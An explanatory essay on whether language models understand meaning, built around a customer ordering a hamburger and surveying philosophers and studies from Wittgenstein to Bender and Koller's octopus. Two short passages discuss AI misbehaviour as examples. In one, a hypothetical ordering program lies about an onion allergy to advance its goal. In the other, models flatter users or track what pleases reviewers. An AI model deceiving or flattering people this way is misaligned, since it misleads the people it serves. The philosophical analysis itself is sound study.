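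The cashier answers the woman's question with another, "Single or double?", and the woman doesn't take this as a refusal. The linguist Marilyn Merritt, who studied service encounters in the 1970s, gives the example of a customer who asks for a bottle of beer. The server asks if he is 21, he says no, and the server says no too. The server's "no" answers the request for beer, which both have kept in mind. "Single or double?" also lets the woman assume that the kitchen has hamburgers. If the cashier then said they had sold out an hour ago, the woman could fairly ask why the cashier had offered a choice.

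Once the woman pays, the restaurant, rather than the cashier personally, owes her a hamburger. If the cashier's shift ends, a colleague has to hand over the food. If the price of beef goes up, the cashier can't come back and ask for another dollar.

When the woman finds onions in her hamburger, she can complain, "I asked for no onions." This reports what she said, but it also gives the staff a reason to make another hamburger. The cashier can accept the complaint or dispute it by pointing to the receipt. If she hadn't said "no onions" when she ordered ten minutes earlier, she could still ask for a new hamburger, but only as a favour.

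### Pushing in and asking nicely

People enforce at least some of these obligations. In a 1986 study, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had helpers push into 129 lines in New York City, at places such as railway ticket counters and betting offices. Each helper said they would like to get in, stepped between the third and fourth person, and left after a minute or as soon as anybody objected. People objected in 54% of the lines when one helper pushed in, and in 91% when two pushed in together. In some lines, other helpers stood directly behind where the intruder would enter and ignored the intrusion. People then objected far less often to a lone intruder, apparently because they thought it was up to the person immediately behind the intruder to object.

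These reactions show that queuing is a norm and not just a habit. Most customers probably hold the menu in one hand, but nobody complains about those who use two. Self-interest explains some of the objections, since an intruder slightly delays everyone behind, but others came from people ahead of the intruder, who lost nothing. The helpers also felt pressure to follow the norm. Some waited as long as half an hour before they could bring themselves to push in, and some felt ill.

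The norms for requests vary from place to place. In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and their colleagues compared requests in several languages by asking people to fill in the missing lines of written dialogues. Speakers of Argentine Spanish chose a direct form, such as an imperative, about 40% of the time, compared with about a third for Hebrew speakers and a tenth for speakers of Australian English. In each group, the most common choice was still a conventional indirect form like "Can you". People's written answers may differ from what they actually say in conversation.

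In a 2018 study, Simeon Floyd and colleagues counted how often people in recordings of everyday conversation in eight languages said thank you, or something like it, after getting what they had asked for. People thanked the other person only about one time in 18. English speakers did it about one time in seven, and speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador, never did. These were conversations among family, friends and neighbours, so people may well be more formal with a cashier. But the way the woman phrases her order is evidently not universal.

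### Bad manners and wrong words

Suppose a man pushes to the front of the line and says, "Hamburger. Now." He has broken the norms of queuing and polite requests, but he has used the word "hamburger" correctly. A tourist who waits his turn, points at a fish sandwich and says, "Could I please have that hamburger?" has been polite but used the wrong word. The cashier would tell the first man that there is a line, but she would tell the tourist that the sandwich is fish.

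Knowing how to queue and when to say "please" isn't part of knowing what "hamburger" means. If it were, the word would change its meaning whenever table manners or shop manners changed. Knowing that "Can I get" introduces a request is an intermediate case, because it is knowledge of English, but the woman would need it just as much to order a fish sandwich.

The norms that might fix the meaning of "hamburger" are those about what people may correctly call a hamburger, which the tourist broke. These norms are social and variable too. Australians call a piece of fried chicken in a bun a chicken burger, while Americans usually call it a chicken sandwich. People also dispute them. The European Parliament, for example, has voted more than once on whether companies may sell a vegetable patty as a "burger". In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) argues that language needs standards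 for using words that are public and have authority, but that people can also challenge and renegotiate. He concludes that language is grounded in the community of its users, and that only those with a certain standing in that community can rightfully take part in the negotiation.

### An order for five red apples

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) also begins with a customer's order. Someone takes a slip that says "five red apples" to a shopkeeper, who opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a chart of colour samples, and counts to five, taking out one apple of that colour for each number. When an imagined questioner asks what the word "five" means, Wittgenstein replies that the story was only about how people use it. "Five" doesn't stand for any object in the drawer, and he was attacking the idea that every word gets its meaning by standing for an object.

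In Wittgenstein's next example, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. The cashier's shout to the kitchen, "Hamburger, no onions!", works in much the same way. Wittgenstein called an activity together with the words that belong to it a language-game. Language-games depend on a form of life, the shared ways of living that give such activities a point. People with no custom of buying or exchanging things could ask one another for food but couldn't place an order in a restaurant. He used the phrase "form of life" only a few times, and scholars disagree about how much he meant by it.

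On Hacker's reading, learning a language is learning to take part in the language-games of one's culture. But he warns against turning this into the theory that meaning is simply use, because some features of how people use a word have no bearing on its meaning. His view therefore allows a distinction between bad manners and using the wrong words.

Hacker suggests looking at how people explain a word when asked what it means. The cashier might tell the tourist that a hamburger is a patty of minced beef in a bun, or she might point to one on a tray and say, "That's a hamburger." Hacker counts both explanations as rules. The tourist can use them to guide his next order and to justify what he said, and other people can use them to correct him. Since rules do these jobs, Hacker argues, nobody can follow a rule that is hidden from everyone, just as nobody could play a game whose rules were unknown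 to all. He therefore disagrees with linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who holds that the rules of language lie deep in the mind and have to be discovered.

Rules also require more than regular behaviour. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. His continuation is consistent with all the examples he has seen, and he could misunderstand any further instruction in the same way. For Wittgenstein, the pupil is wrong because he departs from the established practice of adding 2. On Hacker's account, a person follows such a rule only if he treats the regular pattern as a standard, so that he can see a departure from it as a mistake.

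Philosophers disagree about whether the practice has to involve other people. In his influential 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke suggested that it makes no sense to call a person right or wrong if we consider him in isolation from a community. Hacker and Gordon Baker replied that a castaway alone on an island could set himself a rule and check whether he had kept to it. If they are right, someone following a rule must be able to correct his own mistakes but may not need a society to do it for him. This matters for language models because a system might be able to check its own work even if it was never given a place in human society.

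### What an assertion commits a speaker to

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed the social view in much more detail in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He starts with assertions, which he explains by what speakers commit themselves to and what they become entitled to do. Suppose the woman has an onion allergy, and when she collects her second hamburger the cashier says, "There are no onions in this one." The cashier is now committed to that claim, and if the woman asks, "Are you sure?", the cashier needs a reason, such as having watched the cook make it. The woman is now entitled to repeat the claim to a friend. If the friend asks how she knows, she can refer him to the cashier.

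Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each person keeps track of what everyone has committed themselves to and is entitled to say. A word's meaning is the difference it makes to the score. In Gubelmann's example, calling a ball red commits the speaker to the claim that it isn't white all over, but calling it old doesn't, and this is part of the difference in meaning between "red" and "old". In the same way, calling something a hamburger commits the speaker to saying that it is food and that it isn't a fish sandwich, but not to saying that it is cheap.

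Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot tells red from other colours as reliably as people do, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. This is a reason to doubt that a camera alone could give a machine's words meaning, since a robot that said "hamburger" whenever it saw one would be in the same position as the parrot.

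The theory is less convincing if it leaves out seeing altogether. English speakers expect a competent person to say "That's a hamburger" when looking at a hamburger, but not a hot dog. Brandom accepts that observation matters, and treats reports of what people see as moves that enter the game from outside. So the rules for "hamburger" involve hamburgers themselves, and fully grasping those rules seems to include being able to apply the word to the right things.

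### Reading the rules off the record

Gubelmann, relying on Brandom, uses the idea that meaning is norm-governed use to argue that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. On his account, "This is a dog" can pick out a dog, and a random string of letters can't, because English speakers have norms for using only the first. Nothing else is needed to connect the word to the animal. The problem does arise for the unconscious symbols that some theories place inside the mind, because nobody uses them in conversation, so no public norms apply to them.

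Gubelmann then argues that people who follow norms leave patterns in what they write, and that a model can infer the norms from these patterns. On this theory the norms are the meanings, so he expects no limit in principle to how well a model can perform with language. A theory on which meaning links words to objects predicts instead that models should fail at some tasks. He thinks the success of models after 2022 supports his side. It does support his prediction about performance, but it need not surprise a critic who holds, as Searle did, that a model could perform perfectly and understand nothing.

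Part of Gubelmann's case is in tension with the theory behind it. To show that models don't contain language-like inner symbols, which would need grounding, he cites evidence that models are weak at drawing valid inferences. But if meaning consists in inferences, as Brandom thinks, that weakness implies a poor grasp of meaning. Better inference would remove this problem but weaken Gubelmann's reason for denying that models have inner symbols. He accepts that he would have to reconsider if researchers found good reason to think models have them. He also leaves open whether models understand meaning, so his argument only removes an objection to the claim that they do.

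Wallis similarly proposes that what people write down consists very largely of descriptions of practices. People write about patting cats and what the cat knocked off the window sill more often than they write that cats have four legs and fur. In Wallis's view, a model trained on many descriptions of a parent feeding a child responds to "I'm hungry" by writing another, without forming a concept of food or reasoning about hunger. The rest of the prompt adjusts the description. If it mentions that the child likes cereal, the model will have the mother offer cereal.

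On the same account, the hungry boy whose mother asks about his homework doesn't have to work out what she is thinking, because he recognises the routine and knows from experience how it goes. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, a 2026 article, argues that models can't learn about causes, so they can't understand other minds and therefore can't perform acts such as requesting. If Wallis is right about the boy, many ordinary requests need much less understanding of other minds than this argument assumes.

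His proposal doesn't explain another part of the transcript so well. When the mother asks for the capital of Brazil, the boy says Rio de Janeiro. She tells him to think about it, and he corrects himself and says Brasilia. His first answer fit the homework routine he had learned but was still wrong, so knowing what usually comes next in the routine isn't the same as knowing which answer is correct.

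That distinction is a problem for Gubelmann too. In the basic form of training, a model gets the smallest penalty for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. If most customers in a collection of reviews wrote "hamberger", the best prediction would be "hamberger". By Hacker's standard, this is learning a regularity and not following a rule. However, people also write corrections, dictionaries and complaints about other people's spelling. A model that learns from these can label "hamberger" as wrong, and developers often then reward it for correct answers. Such a model has learned what people treat as a mistake as well as what they usually do, although it may not treat anything as a mistake itself.

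Another objection concerns norms that link words to things. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that debates over language models conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. He builds on the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between representing something through inference and representing it by tracking the surroundings. A text-only system could learn from writing that hamburgers aren't fish, that customers can return the wrong order, and that one should call this kind of thing a hamburger. But it has no way to follow that last rule when a tray is in front of it. Its position is roughly the opposite of that of Brandom's parrot, so anyone who thinks the parrot lacks the concept has reason to hesitate before saying that the text-only system has all of it.

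### Answering for what one says

Critics of language models use the same theory of meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) observes that both Searle's objection and Gubelmann's defence can be seen as arguments about use. Gubelmann thinks that the norms of use leave traces that a model can learn. Searle, on this reading, denies that a program is the kind of thing that can take part in meaningful exchanges.

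Gubelmann himself sides with the critics on a closely related point. In separate work on speech acts, he argues that language models aren't speakers, because speaking is an action, actions require intentions, and models have none. He imagines an assistant that takes an abusive customer's order for Chinese food, removes the insults, corrects the grammar, translates the order and phones the restaurant. The assistant does nearly all the linguistic work, but Gubelmann says that it intends nothing, and that it would be comical to suppose it had mistranslated on purpose if the wrong dish arrived.

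He can therefore tell an agent from a device, because an agent can do something wrong deliberately, whereas a device can only malfunction. For example, the cashier can falsely say the kitchen has run out of onion rings because she doesn't want to open a new bag, knowing that she is breaking the norm against saying false things. In his paper on grounding, Gubelmann similarly says that following a norm requires being able to decide not to follow it.

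The test is harder to apply to a program that pursues a task. Suppose the lunch-ordering program types "severe onion allergy" into the notes for the kitchen. The woman has no allergy, but the program has found that kitchen staff take more care when they see this. That looks much more like a lie than a fault, since the false statement serves the program's goal. Gubelmann would reply that the goal has to be the program's own. But people can lie in pursuit of someone else's goal, just as Omar can order someone else's lunch, so this reply needs an account of what makes a goal one's own. Gubelmann looks for that account in the way living things maintain themselves, but this view faces the same difficulties as other attempts to base meaning on survival.

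The philosopher Jacob Browning thinks intention isn't enough. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, he draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that a mind's thoughts can be about the world only if it has logic, an ability to act rationally towards ends, a grasp of a world that exists independently of it, and a unified self. The need for a unified self bears most directly on the counter exchange. On this view, only a lasting self that takes responsibility for its beliefs can make a claim, and a system that only predicts the next token can't be such a self.

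Browning accepts that models understand language in a loose sense, because they handle it so competently. He compares this with crows that drop pebbles into water to raise floating food. Researchers must then test whether the crows understand displacement, and some crows fail when the problem changes. His favourite example with language models is a question from a 2022 paper about getting a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley. The model's suggestions included inflating the couch so it would float. This is a good example of competence without comprehension, but it is four years old and doesn't show whether a current model would make the same mistake.

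The requirement of a lasting self doesn't depend on examples like this. Suppose the cashier says "There are no onions in this one", and the woman returns ten minutes later with a rash. The cashier can't reply that she was only producing a likely sentence. She has to defend what she said or take it back. A chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't do either the next day, but it might only need a memory. A cashier with severe amnesia would also forget what she had said, yet she did assert it, and she could accept the claim as hers if someone showed her a recording. A system with access to its past conversations can also retrieve a claim, compare it with the facts and withdraw it. Browning has to explain what the cashier does when she accepts the claim as hers that the system doesn't do when it retrieves and corrects one.

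In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) thinks the difference lies in the source of the commitment. He argues that responsibility requires an agent whose thoughts are intrinsically about things and who sees its actions as its own. In his view, a model, which maps inputs to probable outputs, only appears to have such thoughts. This returns the debate to Harnad's question of how symbols can mean something to the system itself, which the appeal to norms was supposed to avoid.

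### When a chatbot gets it wrong

A company can currently be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, as one dispute shows. In 2022, a Canadian named Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

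The chatbot's sentence had much the same practical effects as a clerk's would have had. Moffatt relied on it, and it helped him win his case. But the obligation fell on the company. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that all human exchanges with language models work this way. People decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and it counts as advice or an offer only if people treat it as one. So only people hold one another to norms, and more capable models wouldn't change this.

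Fenoglio argues that a participant must occupy a position in which others can challenge what it says, sanction it, and withdraw its entitlements in a way that has consequences for it. He adds that no behaviour could show that a system occupies this position, because the position depends on the system's relations with others and not on what the system can do. Passing a test on restaurant manners, for example, would not make a program a customer.

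This is a good account of standing in general, but it implies that people and institutions can confer standing. The restaurant in the example is probably a company, which has no body, hunger or mind of its own, yet it owes the woman a hamburger and a court can make it pay. A legislature could presumably also give a program money and make it liable for its promises. Fenoglio only partly accepts this, leaving open whether future institutions could make an artificial system a participant. But if they could, the asymmetry would depend on how people choose to organise things, whereas elsewhere in the paper he describes it as more than a contingent feature of current technology. It would also be strange if a new law could change whether a program understood the word "hamburger" without changing anything in the program.

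Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that companies can take over everything a speaker owes a listener. Speaking creates commitments to a particular person, and he argues that treating a chatbot as somebody's representative doesn't account for all of them. The chatbot seems to be the best candidate to bear the responsibility. Either it doesn't really speak, in which case people are badly mistaken about what it produces, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to it. The Moffatt case only partly fits this. The airline could repay the money, which was what Moffatt had asked for, but it would be odd to expect the chatbot to apologise and mean it.

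Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, and that researchers can test for these commitments by examining how the system adjusts itself to keep pursuing a goal well with the resources it has. This contradicts Fenoglio's view that no behavioural evidence could settle the matter. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, holds that no one can learn the rules for using words without being held accountable for the results, and that this applies to language models too.

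Training a model resembles holding it to account, in that the training program adjusts the model whenever its answers get low ratings, but a new cashier can dispute a correction. If the manager tells her that she gave a customer the wrong burger, she can answer that the ticket was wrong. The manager may then accept that she did nothing wrong and correct whoever wrote the ticket. Training changes a model's weights whether or not the rating was fair. In conversation, though, a model can dispute a correction, and sometimes it is right to, as when a user insists that a hot dog is a hamburger. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this exchange from one between two people holding each other to the norms for the word.

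The way adults treat children suggests that participation comes in degrees. A three-year-old at the counter says "Hamburger!" and her father pays. If she changes her mind after the cook has started, the cashier speaks to her father. She can't owe the restaurant anything, but nobody concludes that she didn't ask for a hamburger or didn't know what one was. Adults treat her as making a request, correct her when she calls a hot dog a hamburger, and gradually hold her to more of what she says. They can build on the fact that she already wants the food and protests if someone else takes it.

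The child's case separates ordering lunch from knowing what "hamburger" means, which the argument from answerability tends to combine. Ordering lunch in the full sense takes someone who can owe money, complain and be at fault, and a text-only system is not in that position. Knowing what the word means takes much less. The owner's son could work the till so badly that customers gave up complaining, because they knew his father would never fire him or make him apologise. In practice he would be answerable to nobody, but he would still know what a hamburger is. A defender of the social view can reply that he learned the word from people who did correct him. That is true, but it makes correction part of how he learned the word, and a language model also learned from people who often corrected one another.

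## How much of this can a system learn from text alone?

A text-only system receives people's written corrections of one another as strings of characters, just as it receives menus, reviews and novels. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no quantity of such strings can teach a system what words mean. Critics of language models still rely heavily on their argument.

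### The octopus on the cable

The argument starts by defining form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. People speak to get something across or to get something done, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the speaker's communicative intent. They write meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. For example, one pair links "Can I get a hamburger?" to the intent to buy one, and another links the same words to a patient's intent to find out what she may eat. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

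An expression also has a conventional meaning, s, which stays the same whoever uses it. The cashier works out s from the words because she knows English, and i from s because she knows she is at a till serving a customer. The training data of a text-only system contain many examples of e, but none of s or i. So, according to Bender and Koller, the system has nothing from which to learn how the three are related.

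Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. As long as A only wants to chat about her day, she may not notice. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes that a person wrote it. Later, a bear chases her. She grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller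 gave much the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Searle allowed his Chinese room to give perfect answers, so good performance by a system trained only on form would not count against his argument. It would count against Bender and Koller's, because they predict that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

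They also imagine a model trained on all the correct Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run one. They agree that this is unfair because the training data lack something the task requires, and they say this reason is what matters.

### Is text only form?

A text-only system receives only characters, but characters can carry information about other things. A tree's rings show which summers were dry, because the weather affected how the tree grew. Similarly, what people write depends on what they saw, wanted and did.

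Bender and Koller discuss a version of this objection. Colleagues told them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input, so a model trained only on the code could learn something about what programs do. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that the model's developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests.

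Ordinary writing contains something similar. "I asked for no onions, so she made me another one" records an order, a mistake and the cashier's response. This sentence can influence what a model predicts about the next complaint without anyone marking it as special. But the comparison with tree rings is limited, because a scientist who learns about a drought from the rings already knows what rain is. Text clearly carries information about hamburgers, but it's less clear that a system with only text to learn from could understand that the information is about hamburgers.

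Bender and Koller also argue against the idea that enough text would solve the problem. Speakers constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good argument against memorising, but a system can also generalise. The models that Lepori and colleagues studied had learned to distinguish impossible events from merely unlikely ones, and this distinction carried over to new kinds of sentences.

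The octopus also has less to learn from than a language model, because it has only heard two people chatting. If the cable had carried camping manuals, reports of bear attacks and arguments about how to sharpen a stick, the octopus might have sent A useful advice without ever having seen a bear. Chatbots in 2026 readily give such advice. This suggests that the octopus fails partly because of what A and B happened to talk about. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because their argument exempts systems that learn from more than form, and developers train many of these chatbots on images and adjust them using people's ratings.

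### What people leave behind in their writing

In 2023, Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs argued that text is so informative because much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, and that a language model reproduces the statistical outlines of these patterns. People depend on the patterns too when they rearrange familiar phrases, which the researchers compare to making a collage.

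Writing about hunger, for instance, follows a recognisable pattern. People mention the breakfast they skipped, the smell from a shop doorway and how they snapped at a colleague. A few lines later they have usually eaten and feel better. A model that has learned this pattern can write a convincing paragraph about a customer who hasn't eaten since seven.

Gubelmann is optimistic, since he thinks a model can infer norms from the patterns that people leave in text. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs hold that written words are only one part of using language, and that a model captures what is common in public writing, clichés included, without the experience of the people who wrote it. Their account explains a model's fluency well, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding unless understanding requires that experience, which is the point in dispute.

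The account also implies that models should do worst on things people rarely write about, such as how firmly they hold a hamburger bun, and better on things many people write about, such as whether they liked the hamburger.

### Borrowed grounding

Harnad (2024) agrees that people do the essential work. In *Language Writ Large*, he tells GPT-4 that he doesn't think it understands, and that he wants to know how it performs so well anyway. GPT-4 immediately agrees that it doesn't understand, and Harnad asks it to stop flattering him and look for counterexamples. Its agreement isn't evidence for his view, because people have written a great deal about how language models lack understanding, and a model would probably say so whether or not it was true.

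Harnad argues that descriptions ground words indirectly, and that this indirect grounding depends on direct grounding through the senses. Like the man who had never eaten a hamburger, ChatGPT has a description of one, but unlike him, it has no experience of bread or meat.

Harnad argues that only content words such as "hamburger" and "cat" need grounding. Words like "if" have no referent, only rules for their use. "No" in "no onions" is presumably similar, so it would be one of the easier parts of the order for a model to handle, even though theories based on mental pictures have more trouble explaining it than most of the order. But content words make up at least 95% of the vocabulary. Harnad offers what he calls hunches about how ChatGPT does so well without grounding them. He suspects that language has built-in regularities that show up only in enormous quantities of text, and that these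 limit what a model can plausibly say next.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, try to make the idea of borrowing precise. They compare two ways a person can get from a question to claims about the world. She can consult written sources and interpret them, or she can prompt a model and interpret its answer. For a situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims she finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, if every claim she finds in it is also in P_human(h).

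Suppose the restaurant's ingredients list supports exactly three claims: the bun contains wheat, the sauce contains egg, and the patty is pure beef. If a model's answer includes only the wheat and the egg, it is sound but incomplete. If the answer adds that the sauce contains onion powder, that claim is a hallucination even if it turns out to be true, because the list doesn't support it. If the list is wrong about the egg, an answer that repeats the mistake is false but not a hallucination.

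Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. In their framework, models use content that people have already grounded. People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, which models lack. The models' apparent competence derives from human experience and practices.

The mathematics helps determine when an answer is reliable, but it doesn't establish this conclusion. Floridi and colleagues assume that the model's route lacks a connection to the world. They also leave it to a person to interpret the answer, so nothing in the framework could count as the model's own understanding. The woman also learns about the egg from text, by reading the ingredients list rather than tasting the sauce, so her advantage must come from other experiences, perhaps of eggs.

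Calling the grounding "borrowed" also leaves open whether the system now has it, because a system's words could be grounded even if that grounding came from the people who wrote the text.

### Referring to things through other people

A system that learns from text alone may still use words that refer to things, because it borrows those words from human speakers. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he shared it with people who could.

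Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argued that even if a model's input is only strings of text, those strings have histories. People used "hamburger" to talk about hamburgers, and the word in the training data comes from those uses. So the word may still refer to hamburgers when a model produces it. If the wind happened to blow "no onions" into the sand, the case would be different because those marks would have no such history.

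The octopus got the word "coconut" from A and B, who had seen coconuts. On this theory, the word in its messages could refer to coconuts, although the octopus couldn't pick one out from a pile of fruit. Bender and Koller treat that inability as a sign that it hasn't learned the meaning. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the inability at least doesn't show that the word has lost its connection to coconuts, though that connection wouldn't help A with the bear.

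But a word doesn't automatically keep its reference when it passes from one speaker to another. Kripke pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. He thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Critics of language models can say that a model has no intentions. A defender might reply that training can take the place of this intention, because it penalises the model when its predictions differ from how people use the word.

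Even if that reply works, it may not help the defender much. The word "hamburger" on a photocopied menu refers to hamburgers, though the photocopier doesn't refer to anything. Similarly, Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about whether a model's words refer, and it doesn't settle whether the model uses them to refer, let alone whether it understands them.

### Training that rewards true answers

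For a model to have its own connection to real hamburgers, something inside it presumably has to be about them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this is possible even for a model that has processed only text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière first separate five things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and action. Relational grounding connects it to other words. Communicative grounding is what two people do when they make sure they understand each other, as the cashier does when she repeats an order. Epistemic grounding links a word to a store of information, such as a database. Referential grounding connects an internal state to what it is about in the world. They think that only referential grounding is central to Harnad's problem.

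They then use a family of philosophical theories about how a state inside a creature or machine comes to be about something. On these theories, a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so, which it can acquire through evolution or learning. Such a state can be wrong, because it can fail to perform that function. Tree rings carry information about the weather, but they don't represent or misrepresent it, because providing that information isn't their function.

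Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in training chatbots, may create such functions. People compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their preferences to adjust the model. Suppose one answer says that an ordinary hamburger is suitable for vegetarians, another says it isn't, and people prefer the true one. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model helped produce the true answer. If this happens often enough, some of the model's internal states are there because they helped it get the facts about hamburgers right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that certain models have the kind of causal history that grounding requires. They add that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

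One difficulty is that reviewers reward answers they believe or like, which aren't always true. Perhaps the model's states function to track what pleases reviewers, and GPT-4's flattery of Harnad fits that description. Biologists and philosophers have a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things that are usually flies. The state in the frog's brain could be about flies or about small dark moving things. Nobody concludes that it is about nothing, so the puzzle may show only that the model's states are less specific than our words. The difficulty is greater for the model, though, because the reviewers' opinions are themselves about hamburgers, and the model has contact only with the opinions.

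The argument also relies on something besides text. People's preferences connect the model to the world, and Bender and Koller already allow that a system might learn meaning if its data include more than form. Prediction alone might sometimes have the same effect. In 2022, Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal numbers, and when they changed those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Keeping track of the board evidently helped it predict. But an Othello position, like a rook, is defined by rules, so a full list of moves specifies it completely, while a restaurant review omits most of what there is to know about a hamburger.

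Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with Floridi and colleagues largely about whether a language model's connection to the world can be its own if it comes through other people. People have many connections of this kind. Everything the man knew about hamburgers before his first bite came through his friend, and we would still say that his thoughts were about hamburgers. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything.

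### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much stronger view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it. They then rely on widely accepted links between mental states. Someone who answers a question from knowledge has beliefs, and someone who makes a suggestion has done something intentionally. So if a user asks where to get a hamburger and ChatGPT suggests a place nearby, it follows on their view that ChatGPT has beliefs and acted intentionally.

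They advise readers to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese room, and say that there is no symbol grounding problem. They accuse sceptics of two common fallacies. The first is to conclude that a model *just* predicts text because it predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is to treat bad performance as proof that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they think.

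The first point applies to many popular dismissals of chatbots but not really to Bender and Koller, who give a reason for thinking that predicting text isn't enough. The second is a fair warning, since GPT-2's reply to the bear attack doesn't by itself show that GPT-2 understood nothing.

The main objection to Cappelen and Dever is that their starting point, "ChatGPT answered", is ambiguous. If it means only that ChatGPT produced suitable words, almost everyone will agree, but nothing follows about beliefs. Drivers likewise say that a navigation system "thinks" they are on another road without crediting it with thoughts. If "answered" means that ChatGPT did what a person does when she answers, sceptics will deny that anyone has observed this.

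Cappelen and Dever expect this reply and argue that such remarks about ChatGPT are not loose talk or pretence. They rely partly on whether speakers take a remark back when challenged. A driver would probably withdraw the claim that the navigation system thinks, while many people would insist that ChatGPT understood their question. That suggests they mean it literally. But A would also have sincerely insisted that B liked her catapult, and she would have been wrong, because an octopus was at the other end of the cable.

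### Comparing ratings of 4,442 words

It is easier to measure how much a model has learned about a word than whether the model understands the word. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* recommends looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If there are none, it's hard to argue that grounding matters for the purpose in question.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind on the senses and the body in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two existing collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how concrete each word is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how much they experience what each word refers to through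 six senses, including interoception, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words.

Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models. According to public information, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on language alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

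They then compared how people and models ranked the words, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose people rank four words for smell as "onion", "hamburger", "chair", "justice", and a model swaps the first two. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

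The table shows some of the results. Its figures for imagining, sight and leg movements come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which covered only the two OpenAI models.

| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How exciting or calming it is | 0.64 | 0.64 |
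| How concrete it is | 0.71 | 0.93 |
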